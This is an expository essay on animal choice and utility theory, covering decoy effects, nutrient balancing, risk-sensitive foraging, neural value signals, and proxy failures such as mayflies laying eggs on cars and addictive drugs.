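An animal's estimates can improve with experience without the animal weighing probabilities in the way expected utility requires. The experiments with flavoured liquids and with sham drinking could not show how animals value a gamble, because neither offered one. Each flavour always brought the same infusion, and in sham drinking, water that had always brought relief stopped bringing any.

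An animal could respond to changing odds without representing them. If it adjusts its estimate of how much water a drink provides a little after each drink, the estimate will hover around 0.5 units for a drink that provides 1 unit half the time, just as it would settle at 0.5 units for a drink that always provides half a unit.

A mouse that relies on the average amount of water each flavour brings can make the wrong choice, as with variable food in the learning model. Suppose a mouse is 4 units short of water and its utility is minus the square of the shortfall. One flavour always brings 2 units. Another brings 4 units with probability p and nothing otherwise. The steady flavour gives a utility of −4, and the variable one gives an expected utility of −16(1 − p). A mouse that maximises expected utility should therefore switch to the variable flavour only when p is above 0.75, whereas one that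 compares average amounts should switch as soon as p is above 0.5.

The equipment that Grove and colleagues built could test this, because it lets an experimenter choose what each flavour does to the body. The experimenter would have to set the effect once per session, since effects that varied from lick to lick would largely average out within a single drink.

The result would depend on what the mouse's late learning signal measures. If it measures how much water reached the blood, the mouse should switch flavours when p is near 0.5. If it measures how far drive fell, the steady flavour lowers drive from 16 to 4 and so produces a signal of 12 each time. The variable flavour produces 16 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the averages are equal when p is 0.75. A mouse that averaged this signal over many sessions would make the same choice as a maximiser of expected utility, without calculating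 a probability.

The signal may measure relief from thirst and not just water, since Grove and colleagues found that infused water produced a smaller dopamine response in mice that were not thirsty beforehand. But the response could grow with thirst in many ways, and only some of them would put the switch at 0.75. Finding the right one would require measuring the response to several amounts of water at several levels of thirst.

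## Experiments on whether animals choose as if by a single scale of value

A mouse that learns which flavour brings the most relief from thirst needs a scale for water only. But to choose between water and food, or between food and safety, an animal has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Some researchers have looked for a common scale in animals' trade-offs and brains, while others have looked for choices that no such scale could produce.

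### Trading sugar against brain stimulation

Rats will work for a weak electric current in certain parts of the brain, although the current provides nothing the body needs. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between this current and natural rewards such as sucrose solution. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) reports that the rats took account of what they gave up by choosing one reward over the other, and that they valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts. Shizgal and Conover concluded in 1996 that orderly choice requires the brain to represent all competing resources on one dimension.

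Suppose a rat is indifferent between a sip of sucrose and a current worth 3 units, on a scale worked out from its other choices. If the rat adds the values of the two rewards, it should like the sip together with a current worth 2 units as much as a current worth 5. A rat that went by the larger reward alone would treat the combination as worth 3.

If the current merely imitated sugar, the result would be little evidence about different needs. Shizgal and Conover addressed this by altering the natural rewards in various ways, and found that the two kinds of reward responded differently. It is harder to tell what the sum shows about drive. If drive is the square of a deficit, rewards for two separate needs add exactly, while rewards for the same need add to less than their sum. But the shortfall is small when the portions are small. At a deficit of 100, one unit of food gives a reward of 199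 and two units give 396, which is nearly twice as much, so a rat with a single need would also seem to be adding.

Spurrett distinguishes two meanings of "common currency". An ultimate currency is any single ranking that an animal's behaviour fits, whether it ranks options by fitness or by the animal's own preferences. A proximal currency is a set of internal states that carry information about value and that the animal uses to choose. The expected number of offspring in behavioural ecologists' models is an ultimate currency, while Shizgal and Conover argued for a proximal one.

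An animal can behave in ways that help it reproduce without having a single scale of value. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. While laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that inhibits movement of its mouth, so it does not eat them. This helps it leave more offspring, but the slug does not have to compare the value of a meal with the value of its eggs.

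An animal's needs compete for the same muscles, which is a good reason to expect some way of settling conflicts between them. This is one argument for a proximal currency, but the slug's hormone settles a conflict without a scale. Brain recordings offer more direct evidence. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* describes experiments on two macaques that chose between bundles of two liquids. An indifference curve joins all the bundles an animal likes equally, for instance a lot of one liquid with a little of the other and a moderate amount of both. Signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes, followed these curves, so they reflected how much the monkey liked a bundle and not just how much of either liquid it contained. However, both parts of each bundle were drinks, so the experiment is stronger evidence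 for a common scale for liquids than for one that covers thirst, hunger and fear.

### Separate targets for protein and carbohydrate

Insects provide some of the clearest evidence that animals regulate several things at once. In experiments by David Raubenheimer and Stephen Simpson, locusts with access to two unbalanced but complementary foods ate from both, in whatever proportions brought them close to the same intake of protein and carbohydrate. If the locusts had been maximising energy, they would have had no reason to balance the two nutrients. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a brainless single cell that can grow into a large mat, also balances protein and carbohydrate by adjusting how it spreads over its food.

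In mammals, the circuits that detect different needs are partly separate. Hunger neurons lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, while many thirst neurons lie in the subfornical organ. The dopamine responses that Mamaligas and colleagues recorded in mice were also tied to particular needs. But the brain could still convert the needs into one scale at a later stage, before making a decision.

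As with food and water, two targets fit into a single utility function. Suppose an insect's targets are 8 units of protein and 8 of carbohydrate, and its utility is:

U = −w(p − 8)² − (c − 8)²

Here p and c are the amounts of protein and carbohydrate the animal eats, and w is the weight it gives to an error in protein relative to an error in carbohydrate. With two suitable foods, it can reach both targets whatever w is. Its choices then show what the targets are, but not how it would trade one against the other.

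An experimenter can find w by offering only one unbalanced food. Suppose the food contains 3 units of protein for every unit of carbohydrate. As the insect eats, it passes its protein target while still short of carbohydrate. It should stop when a little more food would do as much harm through protein as good through carbohydrate:

3w × protein surplus = carbohydrate shortage

| Weight of protein, w | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
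|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

An insect that barely minds excess protein will eat a lot of it to get carbohydrate. Once researchers have estimated w from one diet, they can use the function to predict how much the insect will eat of any other diet, then test that prediction with a second diet.

The desert locust, which eats many kinds of plants, would fail this test. It roughly follows the rule of eating until its surplus of one nutrient equals its shortage of the other. Under this rule, it would eat 12 units of protein and 4 of carbohydrate on the food just described, which implies a w of 1/3. On a food with 2 units of protein to 1 of carbohydrate, it would eat about 10.7 and 5.3, which implies a w of 1/2, so no fixed weight fits both foods.

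A different utility function comes very close. An insect that cares mainly about its total intake, and slightly about balance, could have:

U = −(p + c − 16)² − 0.04(p − c)²

This insect would eat 8 units of each nutrient when it could, and 11.9 units of one and 4.0 of the other on the 3-to-1 food. If it instead gave total intake absolute priority and used balance only to break ties, no utility function could represent its preferences, because none can represent strict priority between two continuous quantities. But the two insects would differ by only about 1 per cent in what they ate, far less than the natural variation between meals. Experiments on diet can therefore rule out particular utility functions, but they can hardly show that an animal has none. They also do not show that the trade-off is made in the brain, because Yoshida and colleagues found in simulations that metabolism can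 produce the same patterns.

### Preferences that depend on what else is on offer

If an animal gives each option a fixed value, its choices should form a consistent ranking. Twelve wild grey jays in Ontario did not choose this way. Grey jays store food for the winter. An experimenter offered them raisins inside wire tubes, where they presumably felt in more danger the further in they went. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options. The table gives averages over the twelve birds.

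| Safer option | More dangerous option | Choices of the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% |

The jays' choices were much more inconsistent than mistakes alone would produce. In a common model of noisy choice, the odds multiply along a ranking. Odds of about 2.4 to 1 and 4.5 to 1 would give 11 to 1 for the last pair, so the jays should have taken the single raisin about 92 per cent of the time.

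The pattern falls short of a true cycle, which would also require the birds to prefer three raisins to one. Three birds significantly did, but none of these preferences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The jays may have followed a simple rule, such as staying safe unless the dangerous option offers a lot more food. Under such a rule, one extra raisin would not be enough to tempt them, but two sometimes would.

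Other experimenters add an option, called a decoy, instead of comparing pairs. If each option has its own fixed value and the animal picks the best, adding a worse option should never make it choose one of the others more often. This principle is called regularity, and it is not one of the four axioms. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002) reports that seven hummingbirds violated regularity when a decoy flower joined two others. Six of them chose the already more popular flower more often. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith, 2002) reports that honeybees and jays also changed their relative preference between two options when a third appeared. In earlier work, some honeybees showed intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and nectar.

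The effect does not require a nervous system. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered slime moulds a choice between a dark patch with 3 per cent oatmeal and a brightly lit patch with 5 per cent (described in National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*). The lit patch had more food, but light harms slime moulds, and they chose each patch about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a dark patch with only 1 per cent oatmeal, few slime moulds went there, but about 80 per cent chose the 3 per cent patch and about 20 per cent chose the lit one.

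*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* suggests that positive feedback can make a slime mould's choices inconsistent. A slime mould decides through the combined reactions of its parts, and movement toward a food source encourages more movement the same way, which can turn a small early difference into a large one. Such feedback need not always cause inconsistency, since in some situations decoys do not affect how colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choose a nest.

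The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has passed one test of consistent choice and failed another. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) used a test from economics that compares choices under different budgets. If a consumer picks bundle X when Y was affordable, it should not pick Y on another occasion when X would have left part of the budget unspent. The rule extends to longer chains of choices, and any data that satisfy it fit some utility function. The worms' choices between two bacterial foods satisfied the rule, so they behaved as if maximising utility.

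*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms choosing between smells had circular preferences. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a cycle even if each member is consistent, as can happen in a majority vote, but the researchers ruled out this explanation. They traced the cycle to single sensory neurons, where one smell changes the response to another. They had searched for doses that would produce a cycle, so the result shows that worms can be inconsistent but does not show that they often are.

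Researchers have found decoy effects in many species. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists dogs and starlings alongside the animals above, and describes a study in which food that cats could see but not reach changed their choices between other foods. These findings are evidence against fixed values for options. They are weaker evidence against a single scale, because an animal could compare two options on one scale even if its surroundings influence where it places them.

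### Whether the animals' bodies had changed

Animals cannot follow spoken instructions, so they have to learn about each option by trying it. This can leave them better fed in one part of an experiment than in another. Schuck-Paim and colleagues argue that many supposed violations of rationality may come from such differences in bodily state.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave starlings a choice between a larger portion of food after a longer wait and a smaller portion after a shorter wait. The ratio of food to waiting time was the same for both, but because a further minute passed between feeding opportunities, the larger portion gave more food per minute overall. The researchers first left out the decoys (additional options that might affect the choice between these two) and instead gave the birds extra food, matching the amounts that two different decoys would have supplied. The starlings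 preferred the larger portion more strongly when they had received less extra food, so hunger alone could shift their preference.

Next, two groups of six birds trained with the real decoys. In one group, the decoys could affect how much the birds ate, and the preference shifted in the same direction, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). One comparison in this group also appeared to violate regularity. In the other group, the researchers cancelled the difference in food with extra feeding and found no shift (p = 0.68).

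With so few birds, the lack of a shift in the second group is not strong evidence by itself. A comparison within each treatment is more informative, because the birds had the same recent diet and differed only in whether the decoy was present when they chose. The decoy's presence had no significant effect in either group, though it should have had one if the starlings were valuing options by comparing them on the spot.

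Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the same explanation to the hummingbirds. The three flowers supplied energy at net rates of 92.0, 81.9 and 59.5 joules per second, and the decoy was the poorest. If the birds chose the decoy a fifth of the time and split their other visits evenly, its presence would have lowered their average intake by about 6 per cent. This could have made them hungrier, which might explain why they turned to the richest flower. But nobody equalised the hummingbirds' intake, so the explanation is possible but has not been demonstrated.

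Experiments on grey jays show how flexible such explanations can become. In one, jays that had recently collected about 25 raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins than jays that had collected about 62. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that the first group had more to gain from extra food. Nevai, Waite and Passino (2007), in *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality*, had to explain the opposite result. Jays given extra food for their hoards became more willing to go 45 centimetres into a tunnel for three raisins instead of 5 centimetres for one.

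Nevai and colleagues assume that reproductive value V rises along an S-shaped curve as the hoard grows. A jay with few stores will probably die in winter anyway, so a little more food barely helps until the hoard nears the size it needs. The advantage of the dangerous option is:

θ = gV′ − dV

Here g is the extra food, V′ is the rate at which reproductive value rises with the hoard, and d is the extra risk of death. The birds in the model make errors and have a bias toward safety, and they choose the dangerous option more often as θ grows. With one set of parameter values from the paper, the chance of choosing it is about 15 per cent for a perceived hoard of 200 items, 29 per cent for 600 and 10 per cent for 1,500. Extra food can therefore make a jay bolder or more cautious, depending on how large its perceived hoard already is.

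This result depends on the jays making errors. With the same S-shaped curve, a jay that always took the better option would accept danger at every small hoard and avoid it at every large one, so extra food could only make it more cautious. The model also needs an explanation for why a few dozen raisins matter to a bird that stores tens of thousands of items a year. Nevai and colleagues suggest that jays judge their hoards by what they have stored recently. This may be right, but bodily state can now explain a shift in either direction, so researchers testing the idea would have to measure what the jays count as their hoard before predicting which way they will shift.

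Later experiments with starlings controlled for the birds' bodily state. The birds chose among five options that differed in delay, or six that differed in the probability of food, and their choices satisfied both strong transitivity and independence from added options. These options differed in only one respect, whereas the animals in the jay, hummingbird and slime mould experiments had to weigh two, such as food against danger. Choosing consistently may be harder when two respects must be combined.

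An animal's prospects can also change when its body does not. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can have intransitive preferences if the foods on offer may soon disappear or come back. Suppose an animal has two chances to eat before nightfall and will die if it eats nothing. A modest meal now is worth 1 offspring. A risky one is worth 1.8 if it succeeds, which happens half the time. If no food will be available later, the risky meal is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, so the animal should take the modest one. If a poor food worth 0.5 will still be available later, the risky meal is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.15, so the animal should take the risky one. The poor food reverses the animal's preference between the other two even though it is never the animal's first choice.

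A theorist could make the animal's choices consistent by describing each outcome as a whole future instead of a meal. This is legitimate if the experimenter can specify which foods the animal expects to remain. A decoy in the laboratory may carry no information about the future, but the animal could still be following a rule that worked in places where similar options did carry such information.

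### Food that an animal met when it was hungry

An animal's current bodily state does not explain every odd choice. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik trained starlings to use one food source while they were underweight and another while they were well fed. When the birds later had both, they preferred the one they had used while underweight, even if it made them wait longer for food. Each bird is in a single state when it chooses between the two, so its present hunger cannot explain why it accepts a longer wait. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, note that researchers have found similar behaviour in fish and locusts.

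In the drive model, the same food earns a larger reward when the animal's deficit is larger. A bird that remembered these rewards would make the mistake of continuing to prefer the source it had used when its deficit was larger, even after its deficits had become equal. Rats that suddenly find a salt cue attractive when they lack sodium seem to avoid this mistake.

Starlings' memory of an option depends on the alternatives they learned it alongside, as well as on hunger. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* reports that when two options had the same delay, the birds chose the one that had been the better option during its training 69.7 per cent of the time. But when both had been the better option in training and their delays were 5 and 10 seconds, the birds chose the longer delay only 19.8 per cent of the time, so they remembered something about the actual delays as well as each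 option's rank.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) argued that valuing food by past need can be adaptive. Their simulated animal has reserves of up to 10 units, uses one in each period and dies at zero. It doesn't know whether times are good or bad. One action pays better in good times and the other, the safer one, in bad times. After each action, the animal moves the action's stored value slightly toward a perceived reward:

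w = u e^(k(r − 5))

Here u is the food the animal received, r is its reserves, and k is a constant. The best k in one of the main cases was −0.2, which makes a unit of food count 3.3 times as much at reserves of 2 as at reserves of 8. Because the animal gives more weight to food it received when its reserves were low, it is more likely to choose the action that works in hard times.

Halpern and Seeman simulated 100,000 winters of 500 periods each and found that simpler animals survived more often. One always took the safe action when it could. Another, with only two internal states, switched to the risky action after that action had yielded the maximum and back to the safe action after the risky one had yielded nothing. The table compares them with an ideal animal that always knows whether times are good.

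| Strategy | Survival, original settings | Survival, changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the conditions | about 91% | about 86% |
| Always safe | almost 91% | about 70% |
| Two internal states | over 85% | about 74% |
| Values based on past need | just under 80% | about 5% |

The animal with stored values does badly because it adjusts slowly. After a long run of good times, it keeps taking the risky action when conditions have worsened. In the changed settings, the safe action yields less in both good and bad times, and the animal has a free choice more often, so it has more chances to choose wrongly.

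Halpern and Seeman acknowledge that stored values have one advantage over the simpler strategies, which require the animal to know in advance which action is safe. An animal in a new place might not know this. Even so, Halpern and Seeman's results undercut the original argument, and it is not well established that the starlings benefit from their preference, although the preference itself is.

### Whether hungry animals gamble

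The threshold model predicts that an animal facing starvation will switch to a variable source of food. An early experiment seemed to confirm this. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a fixed number of seeds when they were getting enough food overall, but a variable number with the same average when they were not.

Later evidence was much less favourable. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed the experiments in 1996 and found that animals usually avoided variable amounts of food or were indifferent to them, but nearly always preferred variable delays. A 2013 review by Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden again found little support for the predicted switch. The squared-drive model predicts that hungry animals will be cautious, but it does not explain why animals generally prefer variable delays.

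A simple way of averaging could explain the attraction to variable waits. Suppose one source always gives a pellet after 10 seconds, and another gives one after 2 or 18 seconds with equal probability. The average wait is the same. But if the animal works out a rate for each wait and then averages the rates, the variable source gives about 0.28 pellets per second (the average of 0.5 and 0.06), compared with 0.1 for the fixed source. An animal that remembers such rates would choose the variable source whether it was hungry or not. Its preference would then be a by-product of how it learns, unrelated to the danger of starving.

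Researchers can test expected utility more closely in monkeys because monkeys will make thousands of choices between gambles. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys traded the size of a reward against its probability as the continuity axiom requires. However, the rewards were of ordinary size, and the axiom is most doubtful when one outcome, such as death, is incomparably worse than the others.

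*Risky choice* describes a test of the independence axiom with three rhesus monkeys. In one kind of test, the experimenter divides all the chances of winning by the same number. If a monkey prefers 3 units of juice for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4, it should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of 3 to a 20 per cent chance of 4, because the expected utility of each option is divided by four. The monkeys seldom reversed their preference, but its strength often changed substantially. A model in which they distort probabilities explained this better than expected utility did. These monkeys therefore seem to combine the size and chance of a reward into one ranking of gambles, but without weighting utilities by the true probabilities.

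### Whether the brain needs a value signal

Recordings of value signals usually come from experiments with a single kind of reward. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield argue that this makes a single scale of value look more natural than it is. An animal outside the laboratory receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself. Reinforcement learning instead assumes that the environment supplies a numerical reward after each action, as a video game adds points to a score. Juechems and Summerfield call this mismatch the reward paradox.

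On their account, as in the drive model, an animal tries to reduce its distance from several set points. When a thirsty monkey works only for water, only one dimension matters, so its distance from the target falls in step with the water it drinks. A neuron that tracked this distance would look as if it coded reward in general. A distance signal and a general reward signal would differ as the monkey filled up, but the researcher has normally ended the session by then.

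Tests that give the animal two needs at once distinguish the accounts better. An animal that is very hungry and very thirsty should prefer one unit of food and one of water to two units of food, even if it values single units of each equally. A learner that assigns one fixed value to each reward would be indifferent. A defender of reinforcement learning can reply that hunger and thirst are part of the situation the learner observes, so the values may change with hunger and thirst. This reply works well enough for food and water, but Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to accept for influences such as nerves before an exam or a commitment to vegetarianism.

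They argue against a reward that arrives ready-made from outside, but this leaves room for a common scale, because distance from several set points is a single number. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, likewise combines many goals with a shared site of valuation. He estimates that there may be about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes, and argues that their reward value is represented in the orbitofrontal cortex. A shared location does not imply a shared scale, because neighbouring neurons could represent the values of different rewards without converting between them.

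In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that brains may not normally compute economic value at all, and that an animal could instead learn directly which action to take in each situation. Neurons whose activity rises with value might then be tracking something that usually accompanies it, such as attention or readiness to act. This makes neural recordings hard to interpret, because better options also tend to attract more attention.

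Changing the activity of such neurons is a stronger test than recording it. Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported in 2020 that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value monkeys placed on individual offers and biased their choices in predictable ways. Stronger stimulation made their choices more erratic. These results make it hard to argue that the signals play no part in choice, at least in monkeys trained at length to choose between drinks. They don't show that untrained animals in the wild choose the same way.

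*Choosing fast and simply* uses starlings to test whether animals can choose using the value of each option without comparing the options. In the proposed mechanism, a bird responds to each option as if it were alone, at a speed that depends on how profitable the option is, and takes whichever option it responds to first. If the bird compared options, choosing should take extra time. If the responses simply race, the bird should respond faster to the option it chooses than when it meets that option alone, because slow responses tend to lose. The effect should be largest for poor options, which win only when the response to them is unusually fast. The starlings' behaviour supported the race model.

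In such a bird, the common scale is the speed of response. If hunger speeds up the response to food and thirst speeds up the response to water, the two could compete without any part of the brain adding up their values. Effort might also affect the choice by slowing a response. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (Millet, Faumont and colleagues, 2025) reports that worms' food choices resemble effort discounting, in which a reward is valued less the more work it takes to get. A race between responses can therefore produce orderly trade-offs, but whether these leave the most offspring depends on how selection and learning have set each speed.

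## Observations of proxies failing and of bodily balance being given up

Selection and learning fit an animal's responses to particular conditions. If the conditions change, the animal can keep pursuing a signal that no longer leads to food, a mate or surviving young. Biologists and doctors have described many such cases. They have also described animals and people that waste away with food in reach, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an organism's highest goal is to keep its body in balance.

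### Mayflies on cars and bridges

Mayflies find water by the light it reflects, which is horizontally polarised (its waves vibrate mainly from side to side). In nature, water is the main source of this light, but many dark, shiny artificial surfaces now reflect it too. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* lists asphalt roads, solar panels, glass buildings, black plastic sheeting and gravestones as examples. Biologists call such a surface an ecological trap, because human activity has separated a cue from the conditions it used to indicate, and animals that follow the cue do badly.

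*Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* describes mayflies that swarmed over shiny black cars and laid their eggs on the bodywork. Each batch contained 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, which soon dried out and died. An adult mayfly usually lives for only hours or days, so a female may lay only one batch in her life.

Bridges trap the endangered mayfly *Ephoron virgo* with two signals at once. The lamps attract the swarming insects, and the asphalt beneath them polarises light as water does. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that a fairly weak torch beam attracted mayflies even under the brighter bridge lamps. It proposes a row of small lamps above the river to keep the insects over the water, which would change the signals without changing the river.

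A mouse whose drinking repeatedly fails to relieve its thirst gradually stops treating water in the mouth as relief. A mayfly misled by polarised light into laying its eggs in the wrong place cannot learn from the mistake, because the eggs die after it has laid them and it will not lay again. Only natural selection can correct the mistake, by favouring mayflies that respond differently to polarised light.

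Selection would favour more careful mayflies only if enough eggs ended up in the wrong place. Suppose a mayfly that tested each surface before laying would avoid every car but lose 5 per cent of its eggs to the delay. Testing would then be worthwhile only if more than 5 per cent of the eggs laid without it ended up on dry surfaces. Photographs of cars covered in mayflies can't show this proportion, because they leave out the eggs laid in the river. Observers also notice a swarm on a car more readily than one over water, so published cases probably make the rule look worse than it is.

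Dragonflies and damselflies may rely less on polarisation alone when they choose a habitat. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* notes that they can also assess other characteristics of water, but that the importance of these relative to polarisation is still unclear.

### Signals larger than any in nature

Animals sometimes prefer an artificial object to the natural one it resembles. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male Australian jewel beetles tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass and small bumps resemble a female's wing cases. Ants attacked one male while he clung to a bottle.

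Such preferences can evolve because selection depends only on how animals choose among the objects they actually meet. Suppose natural eggs weigh between 40 and 50 grams, and heavier ones are more likely to hatch. A bird that always prefers the heavier egg and a bird whose preference peaks at 50 grams will make the same choices among natural eggs. Their choices differ only when someone offers them a 500-gram egg, which their ancestors never met. The peaked preference works like a set point and would protect the bird from the giant egg, but selection would not have favoured it over the other preference.

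### Food with too little protein

An animal can also overeat when its signals are accurate. In 2005 Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer, who had found that locusts have separate targets for protein and carbohydrate, proposed that people regulate protein more strictly than energy. In the past, a diet that supplied enough protein would rarely have supplied far too much energy. Cheap fats, starches and sugars weaken that link because they add energy but little protein.

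If people always ate until they reached a fixed amount of protein, then:

energy eaten = protein target / share of energy from protein

Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, with 15 per cent from protein, gets 300 kilocalories from protein. If protein's share fell to 12.5 per cent, they would have to eat 2,400 kilocalories to get the same amount.

In 2011, Alison Gosby and colleagues gave 22 lean volunteers menus with different protein contents for four days at a time. When the protein share was 10 per cent instead of 15, the volunteers consumed about 12 per cent more energy. They would have needed 50 per cent more energy to keep their protein intake constant, so they compensated only in part. Raising the share to 25 per cent did not make them eat less. The volunteers behaved as though a shortage of protein and a surplus of energy both mattered to them, which a utility function with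 two targets can represent. The trial was too short to show whether the extra eating would last long enough to cause obesity.

### Drugs that act on the signal itself

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value. Bursts of dopamine normally accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen whatever led to them. Many addictive drugs interfere with this signal directly, so the brain overvalues the drug and everything associated with it. Repeated use can also make the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and gets less from other activities. In severe cases, users neglect their health and the people around them.

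In 2004 David Redish suggested a reason why learning driven by a drug might never correct itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the error that drives learning shrinks to zero as the animal comes to expect the reward. Suppose a drug instead produces a dopamine burst that acts as an error of 2, however much the animal already expects. If each error shifts the expectation by 40 per cent of its size, every dose adds 0.8 to the drug's learned value, and a hundred doses add 80.

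One theory holds that cocaine produces a prediction error that learning never removes. It predicts that a new cue paired with cocaine will gain value even if another cue already predicts the drug perfectly. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that the older cue largely prevented learning about the new one, as it does with food. Cocaine therefore does not seem to produce a permanent error of this simple kind. There is good evidence that drugs distort learning, but weaker evidence for any particular account of how they do so.

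The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts may be acting on their preferences. John and colleagues object that equating behaviour with preference rules out any failure by assumption. This is a fair criticism of the definition, which resembles the utility function that gives a score of 1 to whatever an organism does. But Becker and Murphy's model also makes the testable prediction that users who expect a drug to become more expensive next year will use less of it now. Evidence for that prediction would show that addicts look ahead, but not that the drug is good for them.

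### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind have a common structure. They illustrate it with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for each rat tail they delivered. People began to deliver tails from rats they had left alive, and some bred rats for the money. In the paper's terms, the officials were the regulator, fewer rats were the goal, tails were the proxy, and the residents were the agents.

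According to the theory, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when agents gain from producing more of it and can do so in ways that do not serve the goal. Suppose an hour of catching rats yields two tails and an hour of breeding them yields five. Payment per tail then favours breeding, which increases the number of rats, over catching, which reduces it. Agents need not intend to cheat, because selection or learning can also lead them to the method that yields more.

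A regulator can't easily avoid proxies, because it has to choose even though it often can't observe its goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action. John and colleagues add that choosing consistently requires ranking the options, which they take to imply a single numerical proxy. This goes slightly too far, because if one continuous need always takes priority over another, the ranking is consistent but no single number can represent it. They also accept that the number may exist only in an observer's description of the choices, so their argument doesn't show that brains contain a common currency.

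The theory works best where something gains from exploiting the proxy. Many female fish prefer red males, whose colour comes from pigments thought to indicate good condition. Some males have evolved other pigments that may take fewer resources to make. In the Virginia opossum, an observer in 1920 counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that this race lets the mother select healthy young, and that newborns have evolved unusually strong forearms in response. A less healthy infant with strong forearms could then beat a healthier one to a teat. Opossum mothers and female fish can evolve stricter tests, which the young and the males can then evolve to pass.

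The theory explains less about mayflies, because cars don't compete for eggs or benefit from polarising light more strongly. John and colleagues accept that a random change in the environment can separate a proxy from its goal, but this is a simpler process than the pressure they describe in Hanoi.

They also expect failure to be limited when something selects among the regulators themselves. A female that responds to every false signal leaves fewer young, so selection should favour females that use better signals. This protection takes generations to evolve, and a new kind of road surface can spread much faster.

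Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, propose another form of protection. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other goals, each a different proxy for fitness. They argue that these proxies together track fitness better than any one of them pursued to excess, and that addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

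Suppose an animal has ten hours a day and its drive for sweet food never takes up more than two of them, because other needs become more pressing. If sweetness stops indicating food, the animal wastes at most two hours a day, whereas it would waste all ten if sweetness governed everything it did. A utility function with several bounded goals provides the same benefit, so the benefit does not depend on whether the animal compares its needs on one scale.

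Separate drives give less protection when a single mistake can cause total failure, as when a mayfly lays all its eggs on a car. They also give less protection when they compete through a shared signal, because a drug that raises that signal can outweigh hunger, thirst and fear together, even if the circuits for all three are working properly. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue from examples and do not compare animals with more separate drives to animals with fewer.

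In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) objects that economists treat the sale of highly addictive products as a legitimate response to people's choices, and may even count it as an improvement in welfare. He wants economic models to include allostasis, which he considers "fundamentally at odds" with maximising utility.

Sacco's practical point is sound, because a purchase is poor evidence of benefit when the product alters the buyer's valuation. His case for a conflict with utility is weaker, because he criticises theories that equate utility with pleasure, and the four axioms don't mention pleasure. He also describes allostasis as adjusting set points to minimise long-term cumulative costs. If those costs add up to one total, minimising that total is the same as maximising a utility function equal to its negative.

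### What the failures imply about utility and fitness

A mayfly on a car could have correctly calculated its expected offspring from the false belief that the car was water. People provide clearer evidence, because they can know the facts and still pursue the proxy. Someone may enjoy a drink sweetened with aspartame while knowing that it contains almost no energy. John and colleagues point out that this is a failure only if the goal is to obtain sugar. If the person wants to lose weight, the sweetener serves that goal. In either case, the person likes the taste without first calculating how the drink will affect their expected offspring.

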